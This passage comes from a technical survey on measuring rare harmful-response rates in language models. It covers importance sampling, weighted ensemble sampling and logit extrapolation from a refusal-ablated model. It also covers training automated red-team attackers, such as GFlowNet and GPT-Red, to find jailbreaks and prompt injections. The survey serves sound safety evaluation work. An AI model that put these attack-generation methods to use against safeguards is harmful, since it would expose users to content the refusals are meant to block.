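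Sampling directly from the model limits the rate of harms that a proposal distribution could be missing. If 30,000 such samples contain no harm of an overlooked kind, then by the rule of three the rate of that harm is probably below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling can estimate much lower rates for the harms its proposal covers, but ruling out other harms at those rates requires an assumption about the proposal's coverage.

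### Variance, KL and the number of samples

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, and let $g_H$ be the proposal restricted to those. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) = \frac{h^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(g^*\,\|\,g_H)}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces harmful responses. The second is large when the proposal produces them in the wrong proportions, as measured by the chi-squared divergence with the proposal in the denominator. For the lopsided proposal, the first term is 1 and the second is about 250,000, compared with 9 and 0 for the even proposal.

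Forward KL gives another way to judge a proposal. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), the number of samples needed under fairly general conditions is about the exponential of the forward KL from the target to the proposal. For harm rates, the target is the ideal proposal $g^*$. The table also includes plain sampling, which uses the model under test as the proposal.

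| | Lopsided proposal | Even proposal | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard error with 1,000 samples, relative to the harm rate | 1,580% | 9.5% | 224% |
| Forward KL from the ideal proposal, in nats | 6.56 | 2.30 | 8.52 |
| Exponential of the forward KL | 707 | 10 | 5,000 |

In the last two columns, the rule gives the number of samples in which one harmful response appears on average. This is a sensible minimum, but it is not always enough. For the lopsided proposal it is 707, and even 1,000 samples almost always miss half the harm.

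The rule fails here because the logarithm of the ratio $g^*/g$ varies so much. It is 0 for the first kind of harm and 13.1 for the second, with an average of 6.56. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full theorem for rare events, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* includes the term that this variation affects. With $D$ as the forward KL and $n = e^{D+t}$ samples, the average relative error is at most

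$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\!\left(\log\frac{g^*}{g} > D + \frac{t}{2}\right)}$$

where the probability is over responses from $g^*$. For the lopsided proposal, this probability stays at one half until $t$ reaches 13.1. The number of samples is then about 350 million, and the bound drops to 4%. That is a realistic figure, since 350 million samples would contain about 350 responses of the second kind.

The table also shows that forward KL ranks the lopsided proposal above plain sampling, while the variance ranks it far below. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) remarks that a conservative user might prefer to minimise the variance. The choice is less clear for a tester who will run only one test. Plain sampling would find nothing in 82% of tests with 1,000 samples, so the lopsided proposal may be more useful even if its estimate is half the true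 rate. The main danger is that nobody knows whether the estimate misses half of the true rate or 99% of it.

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, which in principle makes it the wrong measure. Within the harmful responses, the reverse KL from the lopsided proposal to the ideal one is only 0.69 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for forward KL and a chi-squared divergence of 125,000. But Yang and colleagues chose reverse KL to train their proposals because a tester has to use the proposal's own samples to estimate any divergence, and those samples lack the responses that contribute most to chi-squared. In a toy example, most batches of samples gave estimates of chi-squared that were far too low, while estimates of reverse KL stayed close to the true value.

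Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, starts with a copy of the model under test and adjusts its parameters. Each step raises a score that tends to increase with the target behaviour, minus a penalty for the reverse KL from the original model. The effective sample size of recent batches sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the cross-entropy method, Iterative Unalignment can start without any harmful samples. When they replaced the reverse-KL penalty with a chi-squared one, the weights of the target responses spread over many more orders of magnitude.

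They tested more than 300 events, most of them the appearance of a particular token in a short output from GPT-2 or the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. These events stand in for harm, and researchers can calculate their true probabilities very precisely, even at one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth.

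That accuracy is enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion. Rates of real harms are harder to estimate, because no single token defines these harms and the score has to cover every form they can take. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the score doesn't cover a kind of harm, the penalty cannot correct the omission.

### Growing many responses side by side

Other methods work on partial responses. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many of them in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and discarding others, and adjusts weights to compensate. Ideally, it would keep each opening in proportion to its probability under the tested model times the chance that a response with that opening ends in harm. The ideal proposal would produce openings in the same proportions.

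Nobody knows that chance exactly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) approximates it with a trained function, called a twist, that makes predictions about the finished response. As Yang and colleagues point out, if a harm is either present or absent, training the twist requires examples of harmful responses, which the tester may lack. If the twist underrates some openings, the algorithm also discards them early and misses any harmful responses that would have followed.

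Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training a twist or a proposal. They adapt weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, which draws every token from the model under test itself:

1. Start $N$ empty responses, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the model extend each one to the next checkpoint.
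3. Sort the partial responses into bins according to how likely they seem to end in harm.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of responses, by copying some and dropping others at random, and share the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 100 responses each start with a weight of 0.01, and at the first checkpoint 98 look like refusals and 2 look like compliance. The algorithm turns these into 50 of each. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.0196, and each compliant response has a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of the compliant responses turn out to be harmful and no others do, the estimated harm rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. With 100 responses, plain sampling could not have given a nonzero estimate below 1%.

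The estimate is unbiased however the bins are drawn, but Liu and colleagues prove that its variance grows when responses in the same bin have very different chances of ending in harm. At early checkpoints, they group partial responses with similar activations, since a judge can tell little from the first few words. At later checkpoints, they group responses by the judge's or classifier's score.

They first tested the method on toxic endings to a children's story, written by a model with 33 million parameters. Every method was limited to 14,336 samples per run. The table gives results for one prompt over 40 runs, in units of one in 100,000. The first row is calculated from the rate of 1.24 that Liu and colleagues found with about a million plain samples.

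| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

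The differences between the averages and the reference mean little, although Liu and colleagues emphasise how close the averages are. At a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, a million plain samples contain only about 12 toxic stories, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. All the averages in the table lie in that range.

The spread between runs is more informative. Squaring the ratio of plain sampling's spread to the best weighted ensemble's gives a gain of 2.2, meaning that plain sampling would need about twice as many samples to match the ensemble's spread. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues have gains of 0.5 and 0.6, which is worse than plain sampling. Sorting into random bins was the worst choice, with a gain of 0.18. A few extreme runs can change these figures a lot, and Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, perhaps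 not with the best settings. Still, all the specialised methods gave a non-zero estimate in most runs, which plain sampling rarely would.

The second test used harmful StrongREJECT requests, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table shows harm rates for Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt from each of three categories.

| Method | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
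| 10,000 plain samples (reference) | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18% | 0.79% | 0 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.79% | 2.13% | 0.57% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 2.23% | 3.19% | 0.31% |

Weighted ensemble sampling was closest each time. The other two methods gave low figures on the first two prompts, as one would expect from proposals that cover only some of the harm. But these harms are not rare. With 1,024 plain samples, the standard deviation for disinformation would be about 0.50 percentage points, against 0.52 for the weighted ensemble, and plain sampling would also have done slightly better on hate and harassment. The weighted ensemble's standard deviation was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three (0.07 points against 0.16).

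The strongest result comes from changing the definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate the rate of very toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the rate of stories above a lower toxicity threshold. The true rate rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The method of Angell and colleagues was within 3% of the reference under the original definition but 58% too low under the wider one, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo was 61% too low. Most versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 2%. As in the two-kinds example, the proposals produced plenty of the harm they were built for but too little of the rest, and the original test did not reveal this.

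Weighted ensemble sampling has a different weakness, because a response must reach the rare region by chance before the algorithm can copy it. If a harm needs four steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, a few hundred responses are enough, because the algorithm copies the responses that pass each step. If the harm depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a few hundred responses will almost certainly all miss it. Subset simulation also breaks a small probability into a product of moderate ones. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks across a population of users.

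### Rewriting one response many times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics. The algorithm starts with one complete response, cuts it at a random point, and has the model under test write a new ending. If the new version has a higher score $s$ for the behaviour of interest, it replaces the old one. If the score is lower, it does so only with probability

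$$e^{\lambda\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}$$

After many steps, the responses follow a distribution proportional to $q(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}$, the same kind of reweighting as in reward training. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to extreme responses. Dorman and colleagues raise $\lambda$ gradually, then pool the samples from all its values as if they were drawn from one mixture, much as with the two lopsided proposals. The constants that make each distribution sum to one are unknown, so the procedure also estimates them from the samples.

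Dorman and colleagues tried this on a story model with 8 million parameters, looking for text that is very hard to read, an unusual failure in a model trained on children's stories. They gave plain sampling and the new method about the same token budget, over 400 million. The new method could estimate probabilities for scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect, and its confidence intervals for those scores were much narrower. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

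This method needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no judgment can't guide the search until it reaches a harmful response. The chains can also get stuck on one kind of failure and miss the others. Those weighted strongly toward unreadable text often ended up repeating a syllable endlessly and stayed there, since almost any rewrite would have scored lower.

Refusals would probably make this worse. The first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses or complies, but a random cut rarely falls within them, and when it does, the algorithm discards nearly everything that made the response extreme. Yang and colleagues also ran this method on their token events and report that it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

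### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate harm rates by extrapolation, without weighting samples. They blend the token scores, or logits, of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 with those of a version without the refusal direction, then apply the softmax. A setting $\alpha$ controls the blend, with 0 giving the less safe version and 1 giving the original. At intermediate settings, harmful outputs are common enough to count, and the logarithm of the harm rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. Their method, logit path extrapolation, extends that line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's harm rate.

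The procedure starts at $\alpha = 0.95$ and moves down in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each setting, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back up, drawing 13 to 100 responses per setting, until a setting yields no harmful ones, and fits the line to the measured rates. If the rate were 30% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at 0.6, the line would predict 3 in a million at $\alpha = 1$.

Such a prediction is sensitive to small errors. In this example, a slope 10% too shallow would make the result about 2.5 times too high. The straight line is also an observed pattern with no theory behind it, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

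The 30-fold reduction in responses in the title is for ranking prompts, which is a different task from measuring a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that drew no compliance in 100 responses and split them by whether the original model complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a random prompt from the group with compliance than to a random prompt from the other group. Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling's score with up to 30 times fewer responses. Multiplying all its estimates by 100 would not have changed its score, so the result supports using the method to rank prompts but is little evidence that the rates are accurate. The method also beat a simple form of importance sampling that sampled only from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning of Angell and colleagues.

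Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation involves no product of token ratios, so long responses cause no special difficulty. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations or red-team tests that end in a pass or a fail. But it can also overlook a kind of harm. Suppose open compliance falls from 10% at $\alpha = 0.6$ to one in a million at $\alpha = 1$, while subtly harmful advice stays at 1 in 10,000 at every setting because it has nothing to do with refusal. With 100 responses per setting, the only harm in the samples would almost certainly be open compliance. The extrapolated line would then predict a harm rate of one in a million at $\alpha = 1$, about 100 times too low.

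## Whether attacker models find every kind of harmful prompt

Even with precise estimates for individual prompts, developers still have to choose which prompts to test. They often have an attacker model write them because it can try far more than people can, but a mode-seeking attacker may keep repeating a few kinds of successful attack.

### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

In each training step, the attacker writes a prompt, the model under test responds, and a judge scores how harmful the response is. Training then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the attacker before this training, and $s(x)$ the average harm score of the responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective as

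$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,[s(x)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural text. As in reward training for chat models, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{s(x)/\lambda}$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and two prompts with the same reference probability have average scores of 0.95 and 0.85. The optimal attacker writes the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, although a tester would want to know about both. Training can also collapse before it reaches the optimum, as it can in chat models.

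Perez and colleagues pioneered the use of attacker models in 2022. According to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), their attackers were effective but produced only a limited range of test cases. Later researchers added a reward for variety. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed that reward as a test, the attacker ended up producing a very narrow set of prompts, some of them little more than "would you" repeated.

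Tava (2026) tracked the loss of variety during training in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. A 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the defender (the model under attack) was trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) of attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, three runs retained 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so a short experiment could have missed the decline.

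A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), identifies the success-only reward as the likely cause of the lost variety. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous round had succeeded. Rewarding success alone therefore pulls the attacker towards what has already worked. When the defender never changed, the attacker retained 50% of its variety after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender also trained. But each figure comes from a single run, and the three earlier runs with a changing defender had all fallen below 75% by then, so much of the gap could be chance.

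### Rewarding novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a reward for prompts that differ from those the attacker has already written. This method gave wider coverage than earlier ones and was at least as effective.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in rewarding a prompt's average distance from all previous ones. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds an outlier with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Even after 100 repetitions, the outlier's average similarity to all previous prompts is only 0.11, so the attacker can keep repeating it for almost the full reward. DiveR-CT instead compares each new prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, which removes the reward after 16 repetitions. It also stops rewarding extra harm above a threshold, so a score of 0.95 brings no more reward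 than 0.85. At a success rate of about 87%, it beat the curiosity method on every measure of variety, though only slightly on average distance (0.378 against 0.360).

### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues take another approach and train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has twice the reward of another, the ideal attacker writes it twice as often but continues to write both. They define the reward as

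$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log c(x,y)\big]\right)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that response $y$ is harmful. The first factor favours effective prompts and the second favours natural ones, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how sharply each counts.

The target distribution is $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute this sum, so the trajectory-balance loss treats it as one more number to learn, $Z_\theta$:

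$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log q(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

Reducing the loss raises the probability of prompts that the attacker writes less often than $R(x)/Z_\theta$ and lowers the probability of prompts that it writes more often. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $q(x) = R(x)/Z$.

This method is closer to ordinary reward training than it may seem. With $\gamma = 1$, the target is again the reference model reweighted by the exponential of a score. When the prompts come from the attacker itself, the average gradient of the loss is

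$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,[\nabla \mathcal{L}(x)] = 2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\frac{R}{Z}\right)$$

where the gradient is with respect to the attacker's parameters. GFlowNet training on the attacker's own prompts therefore follows a reverse KL, even though people often describe it as mode-covering.

In practice, the loss also works on prompts from other sources, because the correct distribution gives a loss of zero on all of them. Lee and colleagues replay a stored prompt from earlier in training in about half of the draws and sample the rest from the attacker, often at a randomly chosen temperature. An attack that the attacker found once can therefore still affect training after the attacker has almost stopped writing it.

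The second stage keeps the prompts that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness, then starts again from the original attacker and trains it on those prompts by maximum likelihood. This is forward-KL training, and every collected prompt counts equally. The second stage took about two hours, after almost 42 hours for the first. The retrained attacker can generalise to similar prompts, but its training data has no examples of kinds of attack that the first stage missed.

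Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, then tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on other models. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that drew a toxic response. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and PPO with novelty is the curiosity method.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
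| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| PPO with novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE wrote almost identical prompts, which explains why it either succeeded nearly every time or never did. The two-stage attacker transferred to all ten other models in the test. In a separate experiment, an attacker trained against Llama-2-7B wrote prompts that worked on GPT-4o 65% of the time.

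The second stage matters, since the first stage alone succeeded only 11.6% of the time on its own target. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. The success rate rose from 8% after supervised training to 79% after both stages, while the average similarity between prompts fell only from 0.62 to 0.54.

### When a GFlowNet collapses

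A GFlowNet attacker can also lose its variety. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained one against a 1.5-billion-parameter model and sampled 1,024 prompts. About 94% of the prompts succeeded, but grouping similar ones left only about 18 distinct attacks. Their version of the curiosity method had a 37% success rate and found about four distinct attacks, so the method's complete failure in Lee and colleagues' table probably depends on the set-up.

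Kwon and colleagues attribute the instability to the learned estimate of $Z$ and to the reward. An error in the estimate cancels on average over the attacker's own prompts, but it adds noise in a small batch and wrongly pushes the probabilities of replayed prompts up or down. The same prompt can get different rewards because the model under test samples its responses randomly. The judge also gives some gibberish a harm score of 0.2 to 0.3, so the attacker may settle on gibberish.

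Their repair, Stable-GFlowNet, compares prompts in pairs, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) = \left[\log\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

It ignores pairs with almost equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It also removes the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$ from the reward and instead penalises a prompt if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. This blocks gibberish without favouring the most ordinary wording.

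| Reward | Loss | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score times reference probability | Trajectory balance | 14 |
| Harm score times reference probability | Pairwise | 20 |
| Harm score with gibberish rule | Trajectory balance | 67 |
| Harm score with gibberish rule | Pairwise | 108 |
| Harm score with gibberish rule | Pairwise, ignoring close pairs | 121 |

In the main comparison, the full method averaged 134 distinct attacks with a success rate of 93%. The largest proportional gain in the table comes from changing the reward, which changes the target distribution. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that variety depends heavily on the target. Avoiding $Z$ doesn't require the pairwise form. Replacing the learned value with a batch average gave 106 distinct attacks, about the same as the pairwise loss without the rule for close pairs.

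The pairwise loss can also be nearly zero for an attacker that has missed half of its target. Suppose two kinds of attack should be equally likely, but the attacker writes the second only once in a million prompts. Two prompts sampled from the attacker are almost always of the same kind, so the average loss is about 0.0004. Replaying old prompts helps if the attacker has already found the second kind, but otherwise training gives almost no sign that anything is missing.

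Kwon and colleagues also tested whether one attacker's prompts cover another's by training the target model to refuse one set and then attacking it with the other. A model trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts still failed on 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while one trained on Stable-GFlowNet's failed on only 0.03% of the plain GFlowNet's. This comparison is better evidence of breadth than a count of clusters, although both attackers began from the same model and learned from the same judge.

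### Choosing diverse goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into generating attack goals and achieving them. A language model first produces a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing collection of human attacks. Each goal has its own yes-or-no test for success. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. An added reward keeps the attacker's first prompt close to a simple example for that goal, which makes it harder to use the same attack for every goal.

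The attacker can still use one trick for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues let it make several attempts in a row and reward each attempt for differing from the earlier ones. To compare style alone, they remove from each embedding the directions that describe the goals. They test attackers on 654 new goals against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean greater average distance.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
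|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity method | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals, single attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success rates come from a general moderation model that checks for any unsafe content. The single-attempt attacker got a response that met the specific goal only 15% of the time, and the multi-attempt attackers did so 3% of the time. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attackers often ignored the goal and produced whatever the moderation model would flag. A varied list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacks test those goals.

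The method worked better for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads for a user, such as a web page. The only measure of success for these attacks was the goal's own test, which the trained attackers passed 32% to 42% of the time.

### Training against many defenders

OpenAI has since trained a much larger attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). Training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. GPT-Red focuses on prompt injections. Before submitting an attack, it can try versions on the defender, read the results and revise. The defenders train at the same time, so attacks that worked earlier may stop working.

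In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the collapse, because no single attack worked on all of them. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models, attacks it found for one model often failed on others, which suggests it was adapting to each.

GPT-Red succeeded far more often than human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition. But Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. They judged the diversity of its attacks mostly by reading them. They also say it has had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to get around refusals.

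Human-written attacks give some independent evidence. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack from the competition. However, people wrote those attacks against older models, and someone adapting to GPT-5.6 might do better. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks when tested on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on tasks that the researchers had kept out of training.

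### What diversity scores measure

Most of these studies measure variety by the average distance between prompts. Suppose an attacker writes $k$ kinds of prompt equally often, prompts of the same kind are nearly identical, and different kinds are a distance $D$ apart. The average distance is then

$$D\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

This is $0.5D$ for two kinds, $0.9D$ for ten and $0.99D$ for a hundred. The score can therefore reveal a collapse onto one or two attacks, but it is barely higher for a hundred kinds than for ten. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 has almost no effect on it.

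The distance between prompts is also a poor indicator of whether they work. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, the curiosity attacker's prompts were 0.85 apart on average and none succeeded, while the two-stage GFlowNet's were 0.68 apart and 63% succeeded. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's successful attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite a seemingly high diversity score. They point out that researchers have no agreed measure of diversity.

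Counting clusters gives a more direct answer, but the count depends on the clustering method. Kwon and colleagues grouped the same successful attacks with three algorithms. For Jailbreak-R1, a rival attacker, two of them gave 78 clusters and the third, which looks for dense groups, gave 8. Stable-GFlowNet had the most clusters under all three, with 81 to 107, so its lead is fairly secure. But its attacks fell into only seven of the judge's harm categories, the same number as Jailbreak-R1's. No method produced an attack that the judge classified as a sexual crime, perhaps because the judge classified such attacks as violent crime.

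How well attacks transfer to other models is also an ambiguous sign of their variety. Lee and colleagues attribute successful transfer to variety, while Wallace and colleagues treat failures to transfer as evidence of varied strategies. Both readings are plausible, because a varied collection is more likely to contain a prompt that works on another model, but an attacker that tailors its prompts to each target will also write many that work on only one.

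None of these measures can reveal a type of harm that the judge doesn't recognise, because the attacker gets no reward for finding it. When Zhao and colleagues switched DiveR-CT to a judge that covered more topics, the attacker began to find cybersecurity attacks that had never appeared before.

### Estimating how much the attacker has not yet shown

A tester can estimate how likely an attacker is to produce something new if it keeps going. The Good-Turing method, which LeBrun and colleagues applied to unseen phrases, needs only a count of the kinds of attack that have appeared exactly once. If $n$ successful attacks include $f_1$ such kinds, the estimated probability that the next success is of a new kind is

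$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability that a successful attack is of kind $i$. The chance of seeing this kind exactly once in $n$ draws is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that kind $i$ is missing from the first $n-1$ draws and appears in the next one. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample of $n-1$ draws rather than $n$, which makes almost no difference when $n$ is large.

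Suppose 1,000 successful attacks fall into 40 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next success is of a new kind is 12 in 1,000, or about one new kind in the next 83 successes. This estimate is valid only if the attacks are sampled independently from a fixed attacker, which rules out attacks collected while it was still training. It also depends on how the tester divides attacks into kinds, and a finer division usually gives a higher estimate.

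If a second batch of 1,000 successes includes no new kind, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that unseen kinds make up less than about 0.3% of the attacker's successes.

However, all these probabilities describe only how often the attacker model writes each kind of attack. Suppose it writes two kinds equally often and a third once in a million. After 1,000 successes, the tester will almost certainly have seen only the first two, each hundreds of times, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. That is nearly correct for what this model will write next, but real attackers might use the third kind every day.

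A collapsed attacker therefore gets a very low estimate, which on its own can make it look far more thorough than an attacker that finds many more kinds of harmful prompt. In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker averaged about 940 successes of only three kinds. At most two of those kinds can have appeared just once, so the estimate cannot be above about 0.2%. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes of 134 kinds, so its estimate could be as high as 14%.

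To find the kinds of attack that an attacker model never writes, researchers need attacks from other sources, such as human red-teamers, reports of real misuse or attacker models trained differently. If a human collection contains 50 kinds of successful attack and the attacker model has produced only 30 of them, it has missed at least 20, even if its Good-Turing estimate is low. This comparison can't reveal kinds of attack that are missing from every source.

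## From tested prompts to deployment

A developer who has measured the harm rates of 1,000 prompts still has to predict what will happen with the millions that users send. If a few rare prompts account for most of the harm, a test of this size will usually miss them, however precisely the developer measures each rate. How serious this problem is depends on how much harm rates vary between prompts.

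### Rewording the same request

Angell and colleagues found that harm rates vary enormously even between prompts with the same meaning. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. It refused to paraphrase four, which left 309. The table gives their importance-sampling estimates for one of these requests.

| Model | Harm rate, original wording | Harm rate, worst of 25 rewordings |
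|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 responses per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful response to 17% of the original wordings and 64% of the worst rewordings. The increases for Llama and Phi-4 were similar.

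The worst wording of a request can account for most of the average harm rate. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 wordings in the table, the worst one alone would raise Phi-4's average harm rate to at least 0.7%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording.

Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the harm rates of prompts outside the test set. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30% as the test set and the other 70% as deployment prompts. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test prompts with a harm rate of at most $\tau$. If new prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one with a rate above $\tau$ is about

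$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 test prompts has a harm rate above 10%, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 new prompts will too. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

This was a fairly easy test, though, because the random split put paraphrases of almost every request in both parts. The forecasts were therefore for new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also cannot forecast a harm rate higher than any in the test set. If the highest measured rate is 30%, then $F(0.3) = 1$, and the forecast chance of a higher rate is zero however many prompts users send.

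### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues try to forecast those higher rates. They first convert each prompt's harm rate $h$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log h)$$

with natural logarithms. The score is −2.2 for a harm rate of 0.01%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. It has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can keep rising without ever predicting a harm rate above 100%.

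The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum score follows the Gumbel type, for which the probability of exceeding $\psi$ is

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

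when $\psi$ is large, with $\mu$ and $\beta$ as constants. The share of individual prompts that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, then falls exponentially in the same way, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

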